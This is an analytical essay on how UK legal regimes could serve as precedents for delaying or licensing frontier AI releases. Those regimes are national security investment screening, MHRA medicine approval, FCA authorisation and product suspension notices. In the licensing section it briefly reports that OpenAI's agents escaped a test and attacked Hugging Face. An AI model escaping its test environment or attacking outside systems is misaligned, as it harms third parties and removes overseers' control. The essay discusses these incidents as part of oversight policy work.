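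Greenwoods' *What happened in the first judicial review of the NSI Act?* reports that the court upheld the order as fair and proportionate. By then LetterOne had sold Upp to Virgin Media O2 for less than the £143.7 million it had invested, and the government had refused it financial assistance. LetterOne's appeal concerned only whether A1P1 entitled it to compensation beyond the sale price, according to Mondaq's *Court of Appeal clarifies compensation rights*. Casemine's *Commentary on L1T FM Holdings Ltd & Anor* interprets the Court of Appeal's 2025 judgment as giving no automatic right to full market value.

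A minister who delayed a model because it could help hostile states break into computer networks might expect similar deference from the courts. A regulator acting on other grounds, such as consumer protection, would have a weaker claim to it. Postponing a launch is also less severe than what happened to LetterOne, which permanently lost a business. But the evidence against a new model might consist mainly of test results, which the developer's own scientists could dispute more easily than an intelligence assessment of Russian influence.

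### FTDI and the refusal to suspend an order

A developer that challenged a hold would probably ask the court to suspend it until the full hearing, because the launch might lose much of its value by then. The first company to request such a suspension under the Act was FTDI Holding, a Chinese-registered firm that bought 80.2% of FTDI, a British semiconductor business, in December 2021. The government called in the deal on 22 November 2023, according to CMS's *UK High Court rejects second challenge under UK investment screening regime*, and ordered a sale on 5 November 2024.

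FTDI Holding filed its claim on 3 December, 28 days after the order, which is the normal time limit for challenges under the Act. In February 2025 two judges refused to suspend the order (Brick Court Chambers' *Divisional Court considers interim relief for first time*, 2025). They accepted that damages would not be wholly adequate compensation for losing a strategic investment, but noted that the case concerned property and not personal liberty or privacy (Linklaters' *FTDI interim relief judgment*). The court said it had to show "great respect" to the executive's judgement on national security (DWF's *UK High Court refuses first ever request for interim relief*, 2025) and that national security "must prevail" (Capacity's *High court orders Chinese firm to sell majority stake*).

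The judges offered FTDI Holding a faster full hearing and hoped the case would be decided before any irrevocable step towards a sale. That hearing took place on 6–9 May 2025, according to Mr Justice Butcher in *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*. The court dismissed the challenge, and a procedural flaw did not invalidate the order, as Zar explains in *Procedural flaw under the National Security and Investment Act regime*.

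The expedited hearing therefore came six months after the order. A fast hearing can protect an owner from a forced sale that hasn't yet happened, but it gives a developer much less protection from a release hold, because the loss builds up from the first day. DWF thinks a company would need truly exceptional circumstances to get an order under the Act suspended. If courts treated release holds the same way, a developer would in practice have to rely on the hold's own time limit for protection.

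### Why the Act does not reach a model launch

The part of the Act that covers companies doesn't apply when a developer launches its own model, because nobody gains control of the developer. Under that part, a minister could order conditions on a model's release only if they were necessary to deal with a risk from a foreign takeover of its developer.

The rules on assets come closer to covering a model's release. A model's weights are probably an asset under the Act, because its examples of assets include algorithms and software. The minister may well be able to call in a developer's plan to sell or exclusively license its weights to a foreign company. It is less clear whether the minister could call in a company's download of open weights, since the company gains a right to use them and the Act defines control of an asset in terms of use.

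Even on that broad reading, the procedure would not work for a public launch. The minister would have to give an acquirer a call-in notice, and the review period would begin when the acquirer received it. An open-weight release has thousands of potential acquirers, and nobody can identify most of them beforehand. People who download a model for private purposes are generally exempt. The risk also comes from the model being available to everyone rather than from one buyer controlling it.

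Ministers could not fix this through regulations. They can change which acquisitions need approval and extend the requirement to assets, but only for cases in which someone gains control. An amending Act would need to:

- make the release of a specified class of model a trigger event, or create a separate power to review releases;
- put the developer in the acquirer's place for notices, time limits and orders;
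- replace voidness with a ban on release; and
- settle whether a risk other than one to national security could justify a hold.

Making unapproved transactions void is the part of the existing Act that would work least well for AI releases. It works for shares because ownership is a legal status, and a court can refuse to recognise a transfer. Parliament could make a licence to use a model void, but anyone who had downloaded the weights would still have a working copy. An AI law would have to rely on injunctions, or the threat of fines and prosecution, to stop the developer before release. The Act is a better model for this because its orders can apply to foreign companies that do business in the UK, and the government can seek an injunction even against a person abroad. However, enforcing one against a developer with no UK staff or assets could be difficult.

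## Medicines: no sale until the regulator is satisfied

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a system of pre-clearance for medicines, which several researchers have suggested copying for AI. A medicine needs approval because of what it might do to the people who take it. This is closer to the worry about a frontier model than the reason some company takeovers need approval, which is who the buyer is.

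### The ban and the burden of proof

Regulation 46 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 forbids anyone to sell or supply a medicine, or offer to, unless it has a marketing authorisation or one of a few alternatives, such as a registration for a herbal product. A marketing authorisation is a licence for one product on stated terms, and selling the product outside those terms also breaks the rule. The ban also covers people who make or stock an unauthorised medicine knowing that someone intends to sell it.

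Under regulation 58 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012*, the MHRA may grant an authorisation only if it thinks the applicant "has established" that the medicine works, and that the benefits outweigh the risks to patients and the public. If the evidence is inconclusive, the medicine stays off the market. By contrast, a minister who is unsure whether a takeover poses a risk must let it proceed.

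This difference would matter a good deal for AI because test results are often ambiguous. If testers couldn't tell whether a model's safeguards would stop a determined attacker, a regulator with a standstill power would still need grounds for delaying the launch. Under a burden of proof like the one for medicines, the developer would have to produce better evidence or wait.

The burden also gives applicants a reason to be open. Regulation 57 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* requires them to update their applications with any new information relevant to safety, quality or efficacy as soon as is reasonably practicable. The MHRA told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that it expects applicants to confirm they have supplied all the available evidence for and against the product. Facebook kept trading during the year it declined to explain how Giphy connected to its business, but a drug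 company that withheld information in this way could not sell the medicine under review.

An applicant must normally be established in the UK or the European Economic Area. A similar rule for AI would partly solve the problem of enforcing orders against developers with no UK presence, because they would have to set one up before applying.

### An application from trials to decision

A company with a new heart drug first needs the MHRA's permission to test it on people. Phase I trials give the drug to a small group, usually of healthy volunteers, to check its safety and dosage. Phase II trials test it on a larger group of the intended patients. Phase III trials measure whether it works in hundreds or thousands of people. Regulation 46 exempts medicines supplied for a clinical trial, so the company can gather this evidence before the drug is authorised.

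The company then submits a dossier covering the drug's quality (what it contains and whether the factory can make it consistently), its safety and its efficacy. A team of MHRA assessors, including clinicians and statisticians, reviews the dossier. The timetable for innovative medicines in MHRA's *National assessment procedure for medicines* counts calendar days but leaves out any time when the clock is stopped:

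1. By Day 90, the MHRA sends the company a consolidated list of questions and stops the clock. The company has six months to answer.
2. By Day 150, the MHRA assesses the answers. If only minor issues remain, it sends a second list and allows three months for a reply.
3. If major objections remain, the company instead receives a letter from the Commission on Human Medicines, an independent expert committee, explaining why it may be unable to recommend approval. The company has 28 days to say whether it will respond, and then another six months to do so in writing or in person.
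4. By Day 210, the MHRA grants or refuses the authorisation.

A company that is asked two rounds of questions and takes the full time to answer both could therefore wait about 16 months. It can shorten much of that wait by replying sooner, because the clock restarts once it replies. If it doesn't reply in time, the MHRA proposes to refuse the application. Otherwise, the MHRA refuses only after receiving the Commission's final advice, and the company can ask for a review. The MHRA publishes a report on each new authorisation, and on each refusal unless the company withdraws first.

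After approval, the company must monitor side effects and follow a plan for managing known and possible risks, because some harms will appear only once the medicine is on sale. The MHRA explained to the Inquiry that a trial would need more than 300,000 people to detect a side effect that occurs in one person in 300,000. The MHRA can order further studies as a condition of approval, or later if concerns arise, and it can suspend a medicine in an emergency.

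### How long approval takes

The law sets a 210-day limit but only requires the MHRA to "take all reasonable steps" to meet it. If the MHRA misses the deadline, the medicine remains unauthorised.

Medicine approvals faced long delays in 2023 and 2024. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA approvals miss targets by more than 100 days, data show* put the approval time for established medicines, mostly new versions of existing drugs, at 496 days in December 2023. A later article, *MHRA eliminates backlog of medicines awaiting marketing authorisation*, gives an average of 333 days for the same month. Even on the lower figure, decisions came about four months late. In early January 2024, 1,167 product licences were overdue.

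In March 2024 the MHRA began refusing incomplete applications to stop them holding up the queue. It says it has processed every application on time since September 2024 and cleared all its backlogs by March 2025 (MHRA impact report for 2024–25). The table gives the MHRA's decision times as of September 2026. The last two rows cover medicines that a trusted foreign regulator has already approved.

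| Route | Target (days) | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|
| National, new active substance | 210 | 86 |
| National, established medicine | 210 | 200 |
| International recognition, Route A | 60 | 60 |
| International recognition, Route B | 110 | 109 |

These medians presumably exclude time when the clock was stopped. Medicines UK, which represents makers of generic drugs, says 90% of applications are approved within 12 months and the rest within 12 to 15, Pharmacy Business reports. The 86-day median is also less reliable than it looks, because it covers one month and probably reflects only a handful of decisions. The MHRA approved only 39 new medicines in all of 2025–26.

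A year's wait could erase a frontier developer's whole lead over open-weight models, and a queue would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones. If the medicines system is useful for AI, it will mainly be through its faster routes.

### Routes that shorten the review

The MHRA can take account of a foreign regulator's assessment, and for some of the legal tests it can rely on a European Commission approval without further consideration. In December 2021 it received an application to add Covid-19 to the approved uses of the drug tocilizumab. It agreed 24 days later because the Commission had already approved the change. A UK regulator of AI models would have fewer foreign approvals to rely on, but it might save time by accepting test results from AISI's American counterpart.

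In a rolling review, the company submits parts of the dossier as it completes them. The MHRA assesses these parts early and aims to finish within 100 days of the final submission, excluding a break for questions (MHRA's *Rolling review for marketing authorisation applications*). This route may be the easiest to adapt to AI. Testers could examine early versions of a model during development, so the final review would only need to look for changes. They would have to check that early results still applied, since further training can alter what a model can do.

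A conditional authorisation lets a company sell a medicine before it has comprehensive clinical data. The medicine must be for a serious disease or a public health emergency and meet a need that existing treatments don't. Its benefits must outweigh its risks on the evidence so far, and the company must be likely to supply the missing data. The benefit of having the medicine immediately must also exceed the risk of not waiting for that data. The authorisation lasts a year, and the MHRA can renew it annually while the company completes its studies.

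The MHRA can also grant an authorisation in "exceptional circumstances", where the company shows that it cannot provide comprehensive data at all. The MHRA then reviews the conditions at least once a year.

### The Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine

The MHRA approved the first UK Covid-19 vaccine by a still faster route, regulation 174, which allows the temporary supply of an unlicensed medicine in response to a public health threat. The government had said it would prefer an ordinary authorisation, but the UK followed EU rules until the end of 2020, which required a central EU authorisation for this kind of product, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Ministers had amended the law in October 2020 so that a temporary approval could carry conditions, as the law firm Kingsley Napley explains.

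Pfizer and BioNTech began sending data on their Covid-19 vaccine to the MHRA on 1 October 2020. The health department asked for permission to supply the vaccine on 17 November, and the approval letter is dated 1 December, two weeks later. The letter, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published, cites the advice of the Commission on Human Medicines and the need to curb the spread of the disease.

The MHRA's assessment report (2021) acknowledged that the main trial was still running. More than 43,000 participants had provided safety data, but the companies had followed only about 19,000 of them for at least two months after their second dose. Vaccination had reduced Covid-19 cases by 95% (the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval was 90%). The trial had shown no evidence of serious side effects, though it was too small to rule out very rare ones.

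The MHRA accepted these gaps partly because it kept control over supply. *Conditions of Authorisation for COVID-19 Vaccine Pfizer/BioNTech (Regulation 174)* (2020) covers one named batch and requires approval for each further batch. The companies had to keep sending new data, and the MHRA could change the conditions or withdraw the authorisation. The EU's regulator issued a conditional authorisation on 21 December 2020. UK supply later moved to a conditional authorisation too, and the last stock supplied under the temporary one expired at the end of February 2022 (MHRA (2022)). Pfizer told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the vaccine eventually received a standard authorisation.

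This is good evidence that pre-clearance can be fast when a government badly wants a product, but the speed depended on work done beforehand. Regulators from several countries had already agreed that trials should count laboratory-confirmed Covid-19 cases, and had agreed the lowest efficacy they would accept. This left little to dispute about whether the vaccine worked once the results arrived. Delay would also have led to more deaths, which made it easier to justify acting on two months of safety data. Delaying an AI model usually costs the developer and its customers money, so an AI regulator would seldom have as strong a reason to accept incomplete evidence.

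### The case for approving AI models like medicines

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, made the fullest early argument for this approach in its discussion paper *Safe before sale* (2023). The paper examines which lessons from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could apply to the oversight of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The FDA also requires approval before a new drug goes on sale.

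When the law acts only after something goes wrong, the public or an enforcement agency has to identify the harm, often too late to put it right. Review before sale puts the burden on the manufacturer instead, as the AI Now Institute, a US research group, points out in its study of the FDA. This basic argument for review before sale is strongest for open-weight models.

Requiring approval could also improve the evidence. Large trials are expensive, and drug companies would probably run fewer of them if they could sell medicines without proving that they worked. Methods for testing AI models are much less mature. A developer that needed a regulator's approval to launch would have a commercial reason to invest in better methods. Under the voluntary system, a worrying test result mainly causes the developer trouble.

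### Where the comparison breaks down

The MHRA judges a medicine for a stated use in a particular group of patients, but a general-purpose model has no such use. The AI Now Institute (2024) concludes that the FDA's approach transfers best to specific applications, where safety and effectiveness are easiest to check, and faces "potentially intractable challenges" when applied to foundation models. For example, a regulator could test whether a chatbot gives sound advice about medication, but not everything that people might ask the underlying model to do.

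Medicines, like AI models, have unplanned uses. The conditions for the Pfizer vaccine allowed a prescriber to give it to someone outside the recommended groups. But a prescriber who does this takes professional responsibility for the patient, and people usually use AI models without anyone in that role.

Weighing benefits against risks is also harder for a model than for a medicine. A model's benefits are spread across millions of ordinary tasks, while the most serious risks may come from a few malicious users. The lack of a formula for combining the two is not enough reason to reject the analogy, because the MHRA has no agreed formula for medicines either. It relies on expert judgement, but its experts can compare a new heart drug with existing treatments for the same disease.

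A marketing authorisation also covers a product with a fixed composition, whereas AI developers often retrain their models, adjust their filters or connect them to new tools. The medicines system can still accommodate changes. Vaccine makers that changed their manufacturing process to increase production had to show through side-by-side tests that the new product was comparable. Companies can also apply to vary an authorisation, and in September 2026 the MHRA took a median of 15 days to process minor changes and 62 days for major ones. An AI regulator could use the same approach if it reviewed only important changes, but even 15 days would be too slow for routine updates.

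The lack of agreed pass marks is probably the most serious problem. For example, there is no settled view on whether a model that completes a simulated cyberattack in 30% of attempts should pass. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a commentary opposing this approach, argues that requiring developers to prove a model safe is less reassuring than it sounds. It argues instead for voluntary testing, common standards and a rapid response to concrete threats. Its objection that approval would violate the US constitution's protection of speech doesn't carry over directly to the UK, where the right to free expression allows proportionate restrictions. But its concern about proof applies in the UK too, because if nobody knows what counts as safe enough, a developer can't plan to meet the test and a cautious regulator can refuse almost anything.

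### Approval by risk domain and in stages

One way to set the pass marks is to approve models by risk domain. The regulator would test each model for a short list of dangers, such as helping someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, rather than judge whether it was useful or safe in general. It would publish the tests and the threshold for each danger in advance. The AI Now Institute makes the related point that the FDA's flexible approach to trial endpoints lets it match the rigour of a review to the setting where people will use the product.

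The threshold could be relative. For instance, a model might pass if it gave an attacker little more help than models already on the market. That would be easier to measure than absolute safety, but successive models could each add a little risk and still pass, and the total increase could be large. Approval by domain would also miss any danger outside the listed domains. Drug trials are better in this respect, because doctors also record effects that nobody predicted.

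Staged trials would help with unexpected failures. A developer could first offer a closed model to a few hundred vetted users, then to a larger group, with the regulator reviewing the results in between. The first users could include people who defend computer networks, and even the commentary against an FDA for AI calls early access for them reasonable. The MHRA approves clinical trials as well as medicines, and in September 2026 it took a median of 29 days to process initial applications, so a regulator could check the plan for a limited release without delaying it for long.

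However, patients in a drug trial consent to risk their own health, while the victims of a cyberattack would not have consented to any risk. A trial with vetted users would also reveal little about deliberate misuse, because vetting is meant to exclude the people most likely to attempt it. Specialist testers would therefore still have to simulate attacks.

The authorisation for exceptional circumstances may be a better precedent than the standard one, since no programme of tests could cover every use of a general-purpose model. A regulator could approve a closed model on the evidence that was realistically available, require the developer to report serious incidents, and review the approval every year. This wouldn't work for an open-weight release, because the developer would have to meet the full test before publication, when there was least evidence from actual use. The developer could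 gather some of that evidence by running the model as a closed service for several months before applying to publish the weights.

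## Financial services: approving the firm and attaching conditions

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for financial services, mainly judges companies, whereas the MHRA judges each medicine before anyone can sell it. A firm needs the FCA's permission to give investment advice or lend to consumers, and an investor needs its approval to take control of such a firm. Once a firm has permission, it can usually launch a new loan or insurance policy without asking, but the FCA approves some products one by one, such as investment funds for the general public. The equivalent for AI would be to license the developer instead of approving every model.

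### What a firm needs before it can trade

Under the "general prohibition" in section 19 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, nobody may carry on a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption. Regulated activities include managing investments, arranging insurance and taking deposits. Breaking the rule is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The courts will not normally enforce an unauthorised firm's contracts against its customers, who can usually get their money back.

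To be authorised, a firm must meet the threshold conditions, which are minimum standards set in legislation. They cover the firm's money, staff and systems, its business model, and the fitness of the people who run it. The FCA must also be able to supervise the firm effectively, which may not be possible if a complicated group structure makes it unclear who is in charge. According to HM Treasury's *Creating a Provisional Licences Authorisation Regime* (2025), the FCA must be satisfied that the firm can meet the conditions both when it makes its decision and afterwards.

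Section 55U of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* requires anyone applying to set up a business managing other people's savings to describe the regulated activities they propose to carry on and give a UK address for official documents. The FCA can demand any other information it reasonably requires, and can keep asking until it decides the application.

The FCA can grant a narrower permission than the firm requested. For example, it could limit the new business to professional clients or bar the firm from holding clients' money. Before restricting or refusing permission, the FCA must send the firm a warning notice and consider its response. The firm can then challenge the final decision in the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court.

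The FCA can also impose requirements on a firm it has already authorised, if this seems desirable to advance one of its objectives, such as protecting consumers. In urgent cases, the requirement takes effect immediately and the firm can contest it afterwards. The licensing system therefore requires a firm to get approval before it operates and lets the FCA pause its activities later.

### How long authorisation takes

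The FCA has six months to decide on a complete application, or 12 months from receipt if the application is incomplete. If it misses the deadline, the firm remains unauthorised.

The government intends to cut these limits to four months and ten months, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT response to Financial Services Growth and Competitiveness Strategy cross-cutting reforms consultation* (2026). The same cuts would apply when an existing firm wants to change a requirement, and ministers could later amend the deadlines through secondary legislation, as Simmons & Simmons' *HM Treasury response to regulatory cross-cutting reforms consultation* explains. These changes are not yet law, and UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) shows the bill still in the Commons on 27 November 2026. The FCA nevertheless published its first performance figures against the shorter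 limits in February 2026.

The FCA mostly meets its deadlines. Between January and March 2026, it decided 99.2% of applications of all types within the existing statutory deadlines, and 97.6% on time when the new deadlines were also counted where they applied (FCA, 2026). The FCA's *Authorisations operating service metrics Q4 2025/26* reports a lower figure for new firms, with 92.3% of decisions made within the new targets. For new firms in consumer investments, the figure was only 59.3%, and the median decision took 241 days, or about eight months. A frontier developer could more easily accept an eight-month wait for a licence than a drug-style review of the same length, because it would wait only once, not for every model.

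Whether a regulator meets a deadline also depends on when the clock starts. In an opinion article, *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*, Salem and Borley (2026) argue that regulators call applications "incomplete" to give themselves more time, whether or not this is warranted. They add that the FCA sometimes treats an application as not received because it lacks the minimum information. The 12-month limit restricts how much time the FCA can gain by calling an application incomplete. Treating it as not received is more troubling because neither deadline starts to run. An AI law could avoid this problem by giving the regulator a few days to list anything missing from a developer's filing, after which the clock would start automatically.

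### One investor's route to approval

The rules on changes in control set stricter time limits. Suppose an American investment company wants to buy 30% of a British stockbroker. According to Osborne Clarke's *Financial Services*, it must notify the FCA and generally cannot acquire control until it has approval. After receiving a complete notice, the FCA has 60 working days (about 12 weeks) to assess the buyer's reputation and finances, the people who would run the broker, and any risk of money laundering.

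The FCA can request further information until the 50th working day, but under section 190 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, only the first request pauses the assessment period. The pause lasts until the answer arrives, up to 20 working days, or 30 for a buyer based or regulated abroad. The American company would therefore wait at most 90 working days, or about 18 weeks. LetterOne had no such protection under the National Security and Investment Act, and its first 30-working-day period after call-in lasted more than five months.

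If the FCA worried that the American company would take too much cash out of the broker, it could approve the purchase on condition that a certain amount of capital stayed in the business. Until August 2023 it could attach a condition only if it would otherwise have objected to the purchase. Part XII of the Act now also allows conditions that appear desirable to advance the regulator's objectives. The FCA sets out its proposed conditions in a warning notice, and they apply immediately on an interim basis. It can later vary or cancel them, but it can't use them to set the size of the buyer's stake.

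If the FCA neither approves the purchase nor sends a warning notice by the 60-day deadline, the law normally treats the purchase as approved. This rarely matters in practice, since the FCA met the deadline in at least 99.6% of cases in each of three recent years. That isn't strong evidence that deemed approval makes a regulator punctual, because the FCA also meets about 99% of its statutory deadlines across all applications, including those where a late decision leaves the applicant waiting. A missed deadline would also be more serious for AI, because the FCA can still supervise the stockbroker after a deemed approval, but nobody could supervise every copy of a model whose weights had been published.

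### Restricted permission for new banks and products

Investors are reluctant to pay for a new bank's staff and computer systems before it has a licence, and regulators are reluctant to license a bank that lacks them. Regulators address this through a process called mobilisation. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, authorises the bank with the FCA's consent but restricts what it can do. The PRA normally caps the bank's total deposits at £50,000 and allows it up to a year to finish building the business. Monzo, for example, received a restricted licence in August 2016 and started operating without the restrictions in April 2017.

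The FCA's regulatory sandbox, which opened in 2016, lets firms test new products on a limited number of real customers, with safeguards that the FCA agrees beforehand. A firm without authorisation usually gets a restricted authorisation that covers only the test. If customers misunderstand the product or lose money, the FCA and the firm find out while few people are using it.

The government now plans something similar for young firms that only the FCA regulates. They could get a provisional licence for up to 18 months if they met the threshold conditions for that period, even if they weren't yet ready to meet them indefinitely. The FCA would limit the volume or value of their business and monitor them more closely than fully authorised firms. A firm that didn't get full authorisation before its provisional licence ended would have to wind down its products. Mondaq's *The New Financial Services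 And Markets Bill* lists provisional licences among the bill's main changes.

Two details of the plan would be useful for AI. If a firm applied for full authorisation in good time and cooperated, but its provisional licence ran out before the FCA had decided, the firm could get an extension. This would protect it from the regulator's delay without giving it full permission by default. HM Treasury also expects to exclude most products whose harms may not emerge until after the provisional period, such as pension advice. By the same reasoning, a trial period would suit a closed model whose main risks are likely to show up in early use, but would not work for an open-weight release, which nobody can reverse.

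### The temporary restriction on mini-bonds

The FCA can also make product intervention rules, which restrict how firms design or sell a type of product, because licensing firms doesn't prevent every harmful product. It normally has to consult the public and publish a cost-benefit analysis first. It can skip the consultation if it considers a delay undesirable, for example because consumers are at risk. A rule made without consultation can last at most 12 months, and the FCA can't simply renew it.

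It used this power on speculative mini-bonds. A mini-bond is a loan from an individual to a company that promises interest but is usually hard to sell. Some companies raised money this way to lend to other businesses or buy property, which exposed investors to risks that were difficult to see. London Capital & Finance collapsed in January 2019, owing about £237 million to more than 11,000 people who had bought its mini-bonds.

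In November 2019 the FCA announced a temporary ban, from 1 January 2020, on marketing speculative mini-bonds to ordinary consumers. Firms could still promote them, with risk warnings, to wealthy or experienced investors for whom the product was suitable. The FCA consulted during 2020, and permanent rules replaced the temporary ban on 1 January 2021. The 12-month limit worked as intended, because the FCA had to justify the restriction publicly to keep it.

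But the ban came almost a year after the collapse. The power to skip consultation only helps if a regulator recognises the danger and decides to act. An AI regulator with the same power would need early test results to use it well, especially if a dangerous capability was about to appear in several companies' models at once.

A temporary rule also affects competition differently from an order against one company. If the regulator stopped every licensed developer from giving unvetted customers a tool for breaking into computer networks, none would lose customers to another licensed developer. They could still lose customers to developers of open-weight models abroad, so the rule would need an early review.

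### A licence for the developer and conditions for each release

Under a licensing law for AI, a developer would apply for a licence once, before offering a frontier model in the UK. The threshold conditions could require the developer to protect its weights from theft, employ enough competent safety testers, and have the money and staff to handle a serious incident. The FCA checks that individuals are fit and proper to carry out their roles, according to its *Enabling business preventing harm*. An AI regulator could likewise approve the executive who makes release decisions, so that one named person would be accountable for them.

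The licence would cover closed services up to a certain level of capability. Before launching a more capable model, the developer would notify the regulator and let AISI test it. If the tests raised no serious concern, the developer could launch without waiting for approval. If AISI found the model unusually good at hacking, the regulator could impose requirements for three months. For example, it might limit access to 1,000 vetted customers and make the developer disable the function that lets the model run programs on outside networks. The developer could apply to have these limits relaxed as it improved its safeguards.

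A restricted release would be milder than a ban, and the developer would earn some money and gather evidence in the meantime. But limits on AI use don't contain harm as reliably as limits on a bank. If a bank holds no more than £50,000 in deposits, its depositors can't lose more than that. A model with 1,000 users could still cause enormous damage if one of them used it to attack a hospital. Disabling a function only partly helps, since a user might ask the model to write an attack program and then run it on their own computer. The regulator would still need to be able to stop the release if it didn't know that the restrictions worked.

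Publishing a model's weights should probably require a separate permission. An authorised financial firm that wants to start a new regulated activity must apply to vary its permission, even if it has an excellent record in its existing business. A developer licensed for closed services could likewise have to apply again before its first open-weight release. The regulator would also have to decide whether to approve each later open-weight release, since it could not add conditions after the weights were published.

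Licensing could also cover conduct that a release hold can't. A licence could require a developer to isolate its internal tests and report escapes, and those conditions would have applied to OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Change-in-control rules could let the regulator check whether a new owner would maintain a developer's safety work, even if the owner posed no risk to national security. The regulator would learn about each developer over several releases, so it might need less time to review later ones.

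### Whether a fit developer can still release an unsafe model

Well-resourced, authorised firms have sold harmful financial products. Payment protection insurance was meant to cover loan repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost their job, but for years British banks sold it to many people who could never have made a successful claim. They and other firms paid more than £38 billion in compensation. The threshold conditions did not prevent this, because a bank can have enough capital, experienced managers and good computer systems and still have a strong incentive to sell a bad product.

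AI developers have commercial incentives too, but they also have to discover what a model can do after training it, whereas a bank writes the terms of the insurance it sells. Even a careful developer may miss a dangerous ability because its testers didn't know how to bring it out. OpenAI would very likely have met any reasonable standard for staff and resources in the summer of 2026, and its agents still escaped from a test. A licence is evidence that a developer is likely to look for dangers and take them seriously, but not that a particular model is safe.

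A licence can create false confidence. London Capital & Finance mentioned its FCA authorisation when marketing its mini-bonds, although issuing them was not itself a regulated activity. Customers could easily assume that the regulator had checked the investment. A company choosing an AI model for its customer service might make the same mistake if the developer advertised itself as licensed, so the law should require developers to state which models the regulator has reviewed.

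The best argument for licensing developers anyway is that some risks depend mainly on the developer. A developer with poor security could have the weights of any of its models stolen, and one with a weak incident team would respond slowly whichever model failed. It makes sense to check security and incident response once and then monitor them. The risk that a model helps someone build a weapon depends much more on the model, so each major release needs fresh tests.

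Licensing also puts new entrants at a disadvantage, because a university group with a promising model might not be able to afford the lawyers and compliance department that a large developer could. A high capability threshold would exempt most small developers, and provisional licences could help the rest. But if a small group trained a model as dangerous as a large company's, the regulator would have no good reason to apply a weaker safety test to its release.

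## Suspension notices and emergency bans on suspect products

Officials can stop sales of a phone charger, a cheese or a medicine that they think may be unsafe before anyone has proved that it is harmful. These powers are the closest UK law comes to an urgent standstill. Officials can use them much faster than the FCA acted on mini-bonds, when it announced a temporary marketing ban ten months after London Capital & Finance collapsed. In 1998, government lawyers took about a day to draft a ban on one company's cheese.

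### Suspension notices

Suppose a council's trading standards officers, who enforce consumer law, find that a new phone charger overheats. Under section 14 of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, the council can serve a suspension notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the charger breaks a safety provision, such as the rules on electrical equipment. For up to six months, the business that receives the notice needs the council's consent to supply the charger, offer or agree to supply it, or display it for sale. The notice must identify the goods and give the council's grounds for suspicion.

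When the six months end, the council can serve another notice on the same business only if a prosecution over the goods, or an application to forfeit them, is already under way. This limit is stricter than the one on initial enforcement orders in merger control, which kept Facebook under restrictions for nearly 22 months.

The business can ask a magistrates' court (or a sheriff in Scotland) to set the notice aside, but under section 15 the court can do so only if it is satisfied that the goods don't break any safety provision. The business therefore needs proof to restart sales early, even though the council needed only a suspicion to stop them. A charger maker can get that proof from a laboratory, and the council may have to compensate it if the suspicion was wrong. A developer could rarely prove that a general-purpose model was safe, so an appeal on these terms would be almost useless to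 it. An AI law should let the court ask whether the regulator still has reasonable grounds for its suspicion.

*The General Product Safety Regulations 2005* cover consumer products more widely and require businesses to supply only safe ones. Regulation 11 has the same suspicion threshold as the 1987 Act, but a notice lasts for "the period needed to organise appropriate safety evaluations, checks and controls". Tying the length of a notice to the work officials need to do would be risky for AI, because a regulator with too few testers could say that it needed many months. On appeal, a court can set a notice aside if the product complied, and also if the notice was out of proportion to the risk.

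Officials need stronger evidence to take a product off the market permanently. Regulation 14 of *The General Product Safety Regulations 2005* lets them serve a withdrawal notice only if they have reasonable grounds for believing, not just suspecting, that the product is dangerous.

Officials usually start by asking the business to act. The *Explanatory Note* to the 2005 Regulations describes a duty to encourage voluntary compliance, except when the risk is serious, and a duty to take account of the precautionary principle, which roughly means that officials needn't wait for full scientific proof. Business Companion, a guidance service for traders, says officials use safety notices only when voluntary action hasn't controlled the risk, and must hear from the businesses first whenever feasible. AISI already relies on voluntary action by developers, but no official can issue a notice if that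 fails.

Both kinds of suspension notice require an existing rule that the product may have broken. There is no general rule against releasing an unsafe frontier model, so a regulator with a power copied from section 14 would have no rule that it could suspect the developer of breaking. Parliament would have to create a safety duty first, or let the regulator act on a suspicion of danger alone.

### Whether the 2025 Act could reach software

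The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers replace much of this law through regulations, which can set product standards and create civil and criminal penalties, as Popat, Dilworth and Maxwell (2025) explain in *A new dawn*. Most of the Act took effect on 21 July 2025. Jones Day's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill Receives Royal Assent* (2025) lists its amendments to the 1987 Act among the exceptions, so the power to serve suspension notices did not change that day. The new Act leaves most of the detailed safety rules to later regulations, and Freshfields' *The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act enters into force* notes that businesses were still waiting for drafts at the time.

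The Act defines a product as a tangible item, but regulations can also cover its intangible components, including software, according to Jones Day. Burges Salmon's *Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025* says regulations can cover digital elements "embedded in or associated with a product". Ministers could therefore set safety requirements for an AI model inside a talking toy, and probably for an app that controls a heater.

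They could not use the Act to delay the launch of a chatbot that people use through a website, because the developer isn't supplying a tangible item. A court would probably reject the argument that the chatbot is "associated with" every laptop that can open it, because the Act would then cover nearly all software, and the court would expect Parliament to have said so explicitly.

Open weights raise the same problem. If a manufacturer put a downloaded model into a household robot, officials might be able to stop sales of the robot, but the weights would still be online. Ministers would need a new Act to stop the developer from publishing them.

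### Eastside Cheese

In April 1998 a 12-year-old boy became seriously ill after eating cheese contaminated with E. coli O157, a strain of bacteria that can cause kidney failure. Investigators traced the cheese to R. A. Duckett & Co, a producer in Somerset. Health officials asked for a draft order on the evening of 19 May and saw it late the next afternoon, according to Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament. Tessa Jowell, the public health minister, signed it that day.

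She used section 13 of the Food Safety Act 1990, which lets ministers ban commercial dealings in food that involve, or may involve, "imminent risk of injury to health". The *Food (Cheese) (Emergency Control) Order 1998* took effect on 21 May and banned all commercial operations with cheese from Duckett's farm, whichever batch it came from.

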